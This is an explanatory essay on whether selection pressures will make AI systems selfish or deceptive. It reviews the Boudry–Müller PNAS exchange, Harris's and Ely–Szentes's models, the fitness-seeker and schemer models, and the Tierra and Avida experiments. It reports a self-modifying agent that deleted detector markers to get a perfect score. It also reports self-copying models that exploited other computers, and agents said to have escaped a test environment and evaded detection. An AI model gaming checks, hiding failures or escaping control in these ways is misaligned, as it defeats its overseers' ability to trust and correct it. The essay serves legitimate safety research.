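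That conclusion seems too strong. Bacteria often pass genes to unrelated bacteria, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread. If rivals quickly imitate a successful AI product, its harmful traits could spread through the industry faster than they would by descent alone. But such borrowing does make it less useful to think of AI models as competing species.

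Intelligent designers can influence both which variants exist and which survive. Boudry and Friederich's main point is about the second, which they consider more important because breeders could still decide what to select for even if variation were random. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich agree about the conditions but say the distinction is decisive for the prediction of selfishness. Nature is full of selfish creatures because selection there is blind. Defining selection to cover every kind, and then predicting selfishness from examples of blind selection, changes the meaning of "selection" partway through the argument.

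Domestication is selection by people for traits that suit them. The usual test is whether people control reproduction. Most cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call them only partly domesticated. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, so docile dogs were more likely to reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, and will try to weed out any that seem deceitful or power-seeking. They point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. The example is dated, since models now do much of the work on their successors, but people still release and retire them.

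Domestication does not guarantee safety, which depends on what the breeders want and whether they can get it. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation is nearly circular, since the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For natural selection to be responsible, deceptive systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich are right that a single scheming system would not be a case of evolution. But a system can pass a test without hiding anything. If a variant happens to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, developers will keep it whatever its motives, if it has any,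 so the explanation is not circular in that case.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could undo domestication even if no company wanted that. They reply that other dangerous technologies became safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but they note that breeders produced useful crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The breeders did have some accidents, such as potatoes that turned poisonous.

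The aviation example shows that competition can make a technology safer when buyers notice the danger and have reason to avoid it, which is a narrower claim than the people who cite it need. A plane crash is obvious, investigators can usually trace its cause, and it kills customers, whose choices affect the airline's success. A model that slightly skews the data for its successor doesn't harm the people deciding whether to buy it. Evidence is needed to establish what AI buyers reward.

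### Where the reply gives way

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, that of feral AI systems, which copy themselves without human supervision. If such systems spread like computer viruses, varied, and competed for money and computing time over many generations, selection would probably favour those that resisted being switched off. Preventing this requires people to stay in control of which systems get copied.

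They also consider the possibility that AI systems escape human control but direct their own evolution. An intelligent system would have little reason to leave its successors to blind trial and error, so natural selection might matter even less than it does now. That may well be right, but domestication is reassuring because people are the breeders. In the earlier example, the company's committee always accepts the version that the later model ranks first. That selection is as deliberate as a dog breeder's, but it follows the model's standards instead of the company's, and nothing in the comparison with dogs suggests that those standards will suit people. The reply to Hendrycks therefore works only as long as AI systems do not control their own training.

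### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026. By evolvable AI they mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. In ecosystems, they write, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

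This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral systems. The three dispute how stable the breeder's position is. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two of their reasons.

Farmers mostly bred animals and plants for traits that had no effect on people's ability to control them. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, does not make it better at escaping. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, which makes a system more valuable but could also help it deceive people or get round human controls.

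Their other reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a selfish trait lets systems make 10% more copies in each round, and reviewers remove a share *d* of the systems that have it. The number of systems with the trait is multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − *d*) each round, so it falls whenever *d* is above about 9%. Modest screening is therefore enough to overcome a modest advantage, which supports Boudry and Friederich. Now suppose the trait comes in two forms, one that reviewers catch half the time and one that they never catch. After ten rounds, the detectable form has fallen to about 0.25% of its original number and the undetectable form has grown by a factor of 2.6. The reviewers would see selfish behaviour almost disappear from their test results while it became more common. This can happen only if an undetectable form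 exists or arises, and the reviewers can't tell from their own results whether one has.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that there is a single breeder. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objection that once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can cheaply copy and alter it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for usefulness in attacks.

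None of this requires superhuman intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals far cleverer than it is. An efficient self-copying system would sooner or later take resources that people need. The three therefore recommend "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and rules that treat variants of a model as genetic material.

The recommendation follows from their premises, since by the antibiotic argument partial control could leave the hardiest systems behind. But it may no longer be possible to carry out, because developers have already published the weights of many capable models and nobody can recall all the copies. Central control would also give whoever exercised it enormous power over the industry. Boudry and Friederich ask only that people as a whole remain the selectors, which is easier to achieve but offers less protection if a few of those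 people are careless.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry answered in the essay and then condensed it into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply. Both sides think blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, but Boudry argues that Müller and the others exaggerate how close it is.

Boudry argues that selection of AI systems by many different people is still breeding. Dogs became so varied because thousands of people with different tastes bred them, and similar diversity among AI users should make it less likely that all systems converge on selfishness. He compares a platform that selects AI for its addictiveness to a tobacco company, and attributes the resulting harm to human greed. He also argues that more capable systems need not be harder to control. Programmers have bred chess programs for strength for decades, and programs that can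 beat any grandmaster are no harder to manage than earlier ones.

The tobacco comparison leaves much of the argument intact, because if competition among profit-seeking companies spreads harmful systems, people suffer the harm whether or not philosophers call the process natural selection. The label matters mainly for the remedy, since a government can regulate a tobacco company but not a virus. The chess comparison is weak because a chess program affects only the moves on a board and has no part in testing its successor. Müller and the others are concerned with abilities that also help a system influence the people overseeing it.

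Boudry's answer on deception is stronger. When developers find a model behaving deceptively, they retrain it, so deception seems to reduce a model's fitness at present. Boudry also cites an argument that competition to release models has given companies an incentive to improve their alignment tools. However, the answer applies only to deception that somebody finds, and this limitation became the main subject of the reply.

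Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that human breeding of AI can go wrong because breeders will inevitably judge complex systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, rather than their inner workings, and tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argue that there is a trade-off between a system's usefulness and how easily people can control it. A deceptive system could also gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, which would make an ecosystem possible.

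They cite two experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. In the other, models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments are evidence that some models can copy themselves, but an ecosystem also requires that the copies differ in ways they pass on to their own copies, and that these differences affect how many copies survive.

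In a second response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably be able to judge AI only by its surface features, and that this carries some risk. But he points out that dog breeders worked that way for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics.

The precedent of domestication is less comforting than it sounds, because an AI model can be copied so widely. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in every million uses. A developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then use the model 100 million times, they can expect about 100 failures. A dog may also have a rare vicious streak, but a breeder can't sell a million identical copies of it in a week. AI developers therefore need a much higher standard of testing than dog breeders did. Methods for inspecting a model's inner workings would help, and Boudry and Friederich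 mention early progress with them.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that because some experts think human society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes in the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that precaution also harms people. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the Covid pandemic over a risk of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine. Boudry still allows that a special rule may be reasonable for irreversible catastrophes. The disagreement is therefore partly about probabilities, which neither side estimates.

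### What selection acts on

Boudry's second essay also draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures, so whole systems don't face pressure to survive. When Birch makes a bad repair in training, the algorithm adjusts Birch's weights, but nothing dies, and Birch gains nothing from trying to protect itself. Drexler adds that many products now combine dozens of models, each of which runs briefly for one task, so there may be no lasting system whose survival is at stake.

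Boudry uses this to argue that language models do not deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mislead predators does not know it is misleading them, but its genes become more common if the trick works. According to Boudry, deceiving people does not affect how widely a language model spreads once it is in use. The model produces deceptive text because it learned from people who sometimes deceive.

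Selection on parts can still produce selfish wholes. Many biologists treat genes as the units of selection, yet animals fight for their lives because an animal's genes mostly share its fate. Drexler's point is stronger in training, where developers break this connection by altering and recombining parts at will, than in the market, where a customer keeps or drops an entire product.

Boudry's claim that nothing depends on deception is also too broad. As Hendrycks points out, people who try to reward a model for true answers are rewarding it for answers they believe are true. If users prefer flattering falsehoods and a developer trains the next model on their ratings, that model will flatter more. Ordinary human choices will then have spread a mildly deceptive trait, even though no system had any interest in surviving.

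The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen reaches a conclusion similar to Boudry's by asking where values come from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen 2026) traces them to the need of living things to constantly rebuild themselves or die. Natural selection gave organisms internal ways to reject harmful actions before those actions kill them. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids a poison that might have killed it. Language models produce things for others, do not maintain themselves, and get their goals from users' prompts. Heylighen concludes that they lack any drive for self-preservation, dominance or resources, though they do absorb human values from their training text. For him, the remaining problem is to make sure they apply those values intelligently.

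This account gives a good reason not to assume that a language model has an animal's drives. It is less useful against Hendrycks's argument, because the selfish systems he describes need no drives, as the liver fluke illustrates. The account also suggests that drives might appear if an AI agent had to earn the money for its own computing power, stopped running when it failed, and made altered copies of itself when it succeeded, since these conditions are similar to the ones that gave organisms their values.

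### How to tell a breeder from an ecosystem

After the exchange, the two sides agree more on policy than on the facts. Both want to prevent the release of self-copying AI agents. Boudry finds it plausible that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry acknowledges that early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but answers that feral AIs, unlike those humans, would have to compete with loyal, domesticated ones. That defence depends on people being able to tell which AIs are loyal, so the problem of judging systems by their behaviour applies here too.

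They still disagree about how close present systems are to an ecosystem, and about whether selecting for ability erodes control. More evidence could help with both, but only if people agree on what to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published eight days after the reply, propose checking five properties:

- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances;
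- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways to vary them, such as rewriting its own code;
- what selection pressures act on the variants, for example from test scores, sales or success at evading controls;
- what access it has to browsers, cloud computers, robots and institutions.

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's lineage, and would forbid agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

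The list helps assess cases that people might otherwise loosely call evolution. One reader answered Boudry's second essay by citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used a swarm of short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. The reader called this functional self-preservation and replication. Of the items on Rana and Singh's list, the agents clearly had access to the outside world and may have been starting new instances. But the reader's account describes a serious failure of control, not yet natural selection, because it gives no sign that later instances inherited useful variations from earlier ones or that the more evasive ones left more successors.

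A system could have all five properties and still be under human control. For example, a research program might rewrite and test its own code in a sealed laboratory. An assessor therefore also needs to ask who can stop the copying. The proposed prohibitions would apply to an agent that rents its own computers, but they would fail to cover a company whose committee always releases the version its model ranks first, because a person signs each release and the lineage records would be complete.

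## Mathematical models of selection among systems that design their successors

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion about selection without a mathematical model. He wrote that biologists and economists have plenty of models to borrow from, and that building one might reveal some ways out of the problem. He wanted any such model to include two things. First, people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. Second, people can make an AI's rewards depend on its results, as an employer does by paying commission.

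Researchers have since built several models. None can establish how real systems will behave, but each shows which assumptions the worrying conclusion needs.

### Two equations from biology

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, tracks how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be a system's value for the trait, *w* its fitness (here, the number of successors it leaves), and *d* the difference between its successors' average value and its own. Let *Z* and *W* be the population averages of *z* and *w*. Then

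Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*

The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W*, is the effect of selection. It is positive when systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The other term is the effect of transmission, which is the average change in the trait between a system and its successors, weighted by how many successors each system leaves. The equation is an identity, so it always holds, but making predictions with it requires values for the fitnesses and for the changes between systems and their successors.

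Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection covers the case where the trait is fitness itself. If successors are exactly as fit as their parents, *d* is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so Δ*W* = Var(*w*)/*W*. Variance is never negative, so selection by itself cannot lower average fitness.

Suppose two types of system are equally common, one with a fitness of 1.0 and the other with 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1, and each type differs from it by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. In one generation, mean fitness rises by the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. After ten generations the fitter type has multiplied by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, while the other has stayed the same size, so the fitter type makes up about 86% of the population.

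Now suppose that every system designs successors that are 0.02 less fit than itself. Selection still adds 0.009 in the first generation, but transmission subtracts 0.02, so mean fitness falls by about 0.011. Selection won't offset the loss in later generations either, because the variance in fitness shrinks as the fitter type takes over. When systems design their successors, a successor can be much more or less fit than its designer, so most of the change in mean fitness may come from transmission, which Fisher's theorem leaves out.

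### A tree of possible designs

In April 2026 Harris published a model of systems that design their successors. The possible designs form a branching tree, in which each system proposes successors with certain probabilities. People control only each design's fitness, meaning the resources it gets for producing successors. If a system with a fitness of 1.2 divides its proposals equally between two designs, it passes 0.6 units to each. The whole population then moves one level along the tree, and the process repeats. Nothing moves back, because a system that redesigns itself is unlikely to return to an old design by chance, whereas a random mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one.

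A system's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its descendants will do, so Harris defines a lineage exponent. If *Zₙ*(*s*) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of system *n* has after *s* generations, the lineage exponent is the value that *Zₙ*(*s*)^(1/*s*) approaches as *s* grows. This is the long-run geometric average of the factor by which the lineage multiplies each generation. If a lineage's mean fitness alternates between 1 and 2, its ordinary average is 1.5 but its exponent is √2, or about 1.41, so a lineage with a steady fitness of 1.45 will eventually crowd it out.

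Suppose design A has a fitness of 1.3 but all its descendants have 0.9, while design B has a fitness of 1.0 and its descendants have 1.05. A's line is larger for two generations, then becomes permanently smaller, because after the first generation it shrinks by 10% per generation while B's grows by 5%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a similar mismatch among coding agents that edit their own code. An agent's score on a programming benchmark was not the same as its potential for producing better agents, so the researchers rate each agent by its descendants' scores.

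Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". When mutations scatter offspring around a peak of fitness, a broad, low peak can beat a narrow, high one because fewer offspring fall off it. Harris derives a formula for this effect. With two varying traits and mutations of variance 1, a peak of height 1.2 and variance 2 gives a long-run growth factor of 0.6, while a peak of height 1.0 and variance 12 gives 0.75.

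A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. If a branch's exponent is lower than the original system's, the branch's share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing, provided that all the exponents exist. Harris describes a line that has no exponent, because it alternates between a fitness of 1 and a fitness of 2 for longer and longer stretches and its average never settles.

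### When fitness rises, and when it doesn't

Selection does not necessarily raise fitness in these models. It acts only on the branches that exist, so if every system designs a worse successor, every branch declines. A good design can also disappear after one generation, because it survives only if it proposes a copy of itself.

Harris first tries a mild remedy called η-preservation, which requires every system to have at least a probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This guarantees little. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the long-run average cannot stay below 0.2, but mean fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

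The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every system to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges on that limit, and nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to it.

To see why, suppose again that the limit is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the group of locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. Such a copy eventually appears, and its line then multiplies by more than 1.9 in every generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 1.9. An unlocked system could have a fitness as high as 2, but at least a tenth of its successors join the locked group, which leaves at most 1.8 outside it. The locked group therefore takes over. The same reasoning works for any higher threshold below 2, so the mean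 must approach 2.

Locking resembles a policy of keeping every old version in use alongside its successors. AI developers save old weights, but the theorem also requires that the locked copies keep receiving resources at the old rate. Cutting every design's fitness by the same proportion would not change their shares. But if customers' tastes change and last year's best design becomes this year's third best, the proof no longer applies.

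Harris also shows that without an upper limit on fitness, mean fitness can reach any level while a large part of the population has a fitness of zero. This happens if each new design is so much fitter than the last that it swamps all the locked copies made so far, but most of its own successors have zero fitness.

A design can also have high fitness and still be dangerous. Harris proves that average usefulness converges along with fitness, as long as the expected usefulness of a design is bounded and varies smoothly with its fitness. But the theorem is about shares of the population. If the share of dangerous systems halves in each generation while the population doubles, the number of dangerous systems stays the same, so the danger remains if one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

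### When misleading the evaluators pays

In Harris's model, people determine fitness, so it can include Cowen's point that people favour AI systems that please them. But a system can please its evaluators without being useful. Suppose an honest system has a usefulness of 1.0 and a fitness of 1.0. A deceptive system has a usefulness of 0.9, but misleading its evaluators adds 0.3 to its fitness, bringing it to 1.2. With these fitnesses, which are the same as in the earlier example, if the two systems start equally common, the deceptive one makes up about 86% of the population after ten generations and 99% after 26.

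The Price equation gives the change in average usefulness as the covariance between fitness and usefulness, −0.005, divided by the mean fitness, 1.1. Average usefulness therefore falls from 0.95 to about 0.945 in the first generation, and to about 0.91 after ten. Over the same ten generations, the evaluators' average rating rises from 1.1 to 1.17, so the systems seem to them to be improving.

Harris proves a more general result for designs in which capability and deception vary independently and their contributions to fitness add up. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, both rise to their highest reachable values. If the example also included a system with a usefulness of 1.0 that gained 0.3 from deception, that system would have a fitness of 1.3 and displace both of the others, so the population would end up as useful and as deceptive as possible. Selection for deception reduces usefulness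 only if there is a trade-off between the two, as in the example, or if no system ever reaches the best combination.

It is hard to know which case is more realistic. Effort put into impressing evaluators may leave less for the work, but the skills that make a system good at its job may also make it more persuasive. Even in the better case, people would rely on very capable systems whose reports they had reason to doubt.

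Imperfect evaluators could still prevent the takeover in the example. If they became good enough that misleading them added only 0.05 to fitness, the deceptive system would have a fitness of 0.95 and would die out, even if nobody ever identified one. Deception spreads in this model only if misleading evaluators raises fitness by more than being deceptive otherwise reduces it, so if there is no such reduction, any gain is enough.

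### Would objective tests help?

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as automated benchmarks, instead of human judgement. In the example, the deceptive system would lose its bonus and its fitness would fall to 0.9, so its share would drop from half to about 26% in ten generations. Harris acknowledges that systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, but argues that this would not specifically favour deceiving people.

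*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how much this distinction matters. In long sessions, the language model behind the paper's self-modifying agents sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and made up the output, without running anything. The researchers were trying to fix this. Their software recorded a special marker whenever an agent really used a tool, so if the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent from 0 to 2, with higher scores for less of this behaviour.

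One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logs of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had disobeyed its instructions by removing the markers the detector looked for, and the fault remained. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible.

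If these scores had been fitnesses, the cheating agent would have outgrown the honest one by a factor of about 1.2 per generation and outnumbered it by six to one after ten generations, like the deceptive system in the example. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a different rule, which favours high-scoring agents with few offspring. The agent did not have to persuade anyone, because the test involved no human judgement. But it scored well by removing evidence of a failure, so its score would have misled anyone who relied on it.

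People discovered the trick. A process with no human judgement would have missed it, so objective tests probably work best when people also inspect the winners. But inspection reintroduces some selection for whatever gets past the inspectors. Nobody has a good objective test for many other tasks, such as explaining a repair clearly.

### A market in which machines make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) use a model of a competitive economy to examine whether market prices might do some of the screening. Cowen welcomed an earlier draft in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

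In this economy each firm runs one machine, whose software contains a single number, *h*. The machine uses its first *h* units of output to make copies of itself, including its software, and the rest to make goods that people want. Firms decide how much electricity to give their machines, and the total supply is fixed. In the efficient outcome *h* is 1, so each machine replaces itself and then makes goods. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with an *h* of 1.01. Whether they spread or die out depends on what buyers can find out about them.

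If buyers can read the software perfectly, the price of the faulty machines can fall to zero. A firm that ran one normally would lose money, so it cuts the machine's electricity, and the faulty line dies out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others, make 1% more copies, and spread. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

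Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the cases in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. A normal machine can produce any reading up to 1 + *a*, so buyers have no reason to reject a machine until its reading is higher than that. Even if they then destroy all its offspring, the faulty line multiplies by at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

per generation, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. When *h* is exactly 1, this expression equals 1. As *h* starts to rise above 1, the expression changes at a rate of *G*(*a*) − *g*(*a*), where *g* is the probability density of the error. *G*(*a*) is 1, because the error never exceeds *a*. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it has fallen to zero at *a*. The rate is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and a small enough excess always pays. However accurate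 the readings are, the efficient outcome is unstable unless they are perfect, and the outcome with no human consumption is again the only stable one.

Screening by buyers removes large faults but lets small ones spread. Suppose, for example, that *a* is 0.1 and the density falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at either end. Buyers catch a machine that makes 1% too many copies only 0.5% of the time, so its line multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and grows. They catch a machine that makes 5% too many copies 12.5% of the time, so its line multiplies by about 0.92 and disappears.

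However, the theorem does not establish how fast this happens. In the same example, even the fastest-spreading fault needs about 140 generations to double in number. If buyers' readings become ten times as accurate, so that *a* is 0.01, it needs about 14,000. In this model, better monitoring could preserve the efficient outcome for a very long time, but not permanently.

The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a 1% excess 5% of the time. The faulty line would then multiply by only 0.96, and the proof would fail. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. With the triangular error, averaging about 150 readings from one line would clearly reveal a 1% excess. Records of each system's ancestry, like those Rana and Singh propose, would make such averaging possible.

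Cowen suggested other changes to the model. Ely and Szentes assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output, but rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. Cowen added that faulty machines might spread at the expense of other machines rather than people. He also repeated his point about contracts, because destroying faulty machines seemed to be people's only strategy. Contracts would help with an AI that responds to payment, but the machines in the model have no preferences, so including contracts would require modelling what AI systems want.

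### Motivations that fit equally well

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which deals with what training leads AI systems to want. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the system that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. It need not involve feelings, and the result can be as trivial as closing every bracket in a piece of code.

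To predict which motivations will gain influence, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects. They use the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Its actions affect the tests and the score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence once the agent is in use. Three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward:

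- A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something that being selected would help it achieve later. If it wants the world to contain more paper clips, for example, it earns high rewards now so that it will have influence after training.
- A "kludge" is a bundle of narrower motivations, such as passing every test (including the faulty ones) and writing answers the grading model likes, that together produce the same behaviour.

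If all three motivations earn the same reward, motivation and fitness have no covariance, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and training cannot separate them. Other influences, which Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, then determine which one develops. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler to represent than a bundle of habits, but habits may be quicker to act on because they need less reasoning. Scheming has the advantage that a huge variety of long-term goals would lead to it. These considerations point in different directions, and the model does not establish how much weight each deserves.

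The motivation developers intend is often at a disadvantage. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that writes correct code will score lower than one that writes whatever passes. Suppose the intended motivation starts with 60% of the influence, a kludge has 25%, fitness-seeking has 10% and scheming has 5%. If the intended motivation grows 2% more slowly than the others in each round, its share falls to about 35% after 50 rounds. The other three gain, but their proportions to one another stay the same. Developers could correct the tests or change the instructions during training so that exploiting a faulty test no longer counts as disobedience.

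Training rarely pushes this process to its limit because many models probably never try the exploits that would earn them more reward, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out. The result therefore still depends partly on the habits a model picks up in pretraining, and not only on fitness.

Motivations that look identical in training can lead to very different behaviour afterwards. Developers can tell some of them apart with an "honest test", in which they offer an AI real control over its own reward in a sealed environment and tell it truthfully what is going on. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that if an AI seeking reward believed the developers, it would take the offer even though this would expose it. An AI that wanted to remain in use (an "influence-seeker") would refuse in order to protect its position. Developers who kept discarding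 systems that failed the test might therefore end up with an influence-seeker, for the same reason that reviewers who catch only one form of a selfish trait leave the other to spread.

Developers might also be discarding the more manageable system. They sometimes use one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking monitor to report misconduct that developers can recognise, because its only goal is its own score. An influence-seeking monitor might not report misconduct if doing so would lead developers to withdraw both copies.

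An AI that seeks reward might care about its reward for the whole task, or only about the rewards that follow its current action. Training may not distinguish between the two, because they behave the same way when developers give a single reward at the end of a task. But Redwood Research thinks the second kind is less likely to seize power, because seizing power in a single action would be nearly impossible.

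Mallen later cautioned that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI reasons about its own goals and changes them, and that this might be the main cause of AI motivations. Goals could also spread between copies of a system after training, through shared memory, much as ideas spread among people. Fitness-seeking may be especially unstable, because reward has no clear meaning in many situations outside training, and an AI that cares only about its current task has little reason to preserve that goal in its future versions. The more AI systems change in these ways, the less anyone can infer about their later behaviour from what training rewarded.

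According to the original account, the model may stop working once AI systems do most AI development, because they might deliberately shape their successors' motivations in detail. In terms of the Price equation, transmission would then matter more than selection.

### What the models leave out

The systems in Harris's model do not communicate, form alliances or change their designs in response to rivals, and cannot combine code from different branches. Each design's fitness is fixed, so people never learn from experience as the breeders described by Boudry and Friederich do. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines cannot respond to firms, although firms can respond to prices.

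These omissions can change the outcome in either direction. Suppose people become more suspicious as deception spreads, so that the deceptive system's bonus is 0.3 multiplied by the share of systems that are still honest. Deception also reduces usefulness by 0.1, and the bonus no longer exceeds that loss once the honest share falls to a third. The deceptive system then levels off at two thirds of the population instead of taking over.

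Suppose developers keep retraining their grader on outputs it has previously approved. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes how this can reinforce the grader's blind spots, as part of a problem it calls evaluator drift. If the bonus is 0.3 times the share of systems that are deceptive, deception dies out when it starts below a third of the population and takes over when it starts above a third. In a model with fixed fitnesses, the winner would be the same whatever the starting shares.

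*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) is an attempt to let evaluators change without drifting in this way. Earlier self-modifying agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, faced a fixed standard, which they could exhaust or exploit. In the newer design, agents and their evaluators evolve together, but the system adopts a new evaluator only if it passes a check against known correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. This should limit drift on tasks that have such answers, but it helps less with tasks that people give to a model because they can't judge the answers themselves.

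Communication between systems would make fitness depend on who does the grading. Two models that grade each other's successors could both do well by giving generous scores, even if an independent grader would rate each as mediocre. This cannot happen in Harris's model, because each design has a single fitness regardless of its neighbours.

For control over training, the most important limitation is the assumption that people always allocate the resources. At the software company whose committee always accepted the ranking model's first choice, that model in effect allocated them. Harris's theorem could still hold there, but the population would converge on whatever the ranking model favoured. A system might also argue for more computing time for its own successors. If its arguments added 0.3 to its fitness, it would spread exactly as the deceptive system does, even if everything it said was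 true. Objective tests of usefulness would remove this advantage only if their results also determined how computing time was allocated.

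## Experiments in which programs and models compete

Researchers can let programs compete and count which ones multiply, rather than assuming how fit each design is, as a mathematical model must. They did this with simple programs long before language models existed.

### Programs that copy themselves

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copying sometimes introduced errors, so offspring could differ from their parents. The programs took turns on the processor and shared a limited memory. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted some programs, starting with old and error-prone ones. Ray set no task, so a program's fitness depended only on how many copies it left.

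Shorter programs soon appeared and had an advantage because they took less time to copy. One had only 45 instructions and had lost the part that does the copying. This parasite multiplied by running its neighbours' copying instructions. Resistant hosts then spread, followed by hyperparasites, which took the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect this kind of evolution in an ecosystem without a breeder.

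Avida, which Charles Ofria and colleagues began developing in 1993, is closer to breeding. Its programs also copy themselves with errors, but they get extra processor time for performing logical operations that the experimenter has chosen to reward. Ofria once tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, Avida measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same input numbers, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time, so that some of them passed the test.

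These programs were far too simple to plan, so a test that removes whatever it detects can produce concealment even in systems with no motive to hide.

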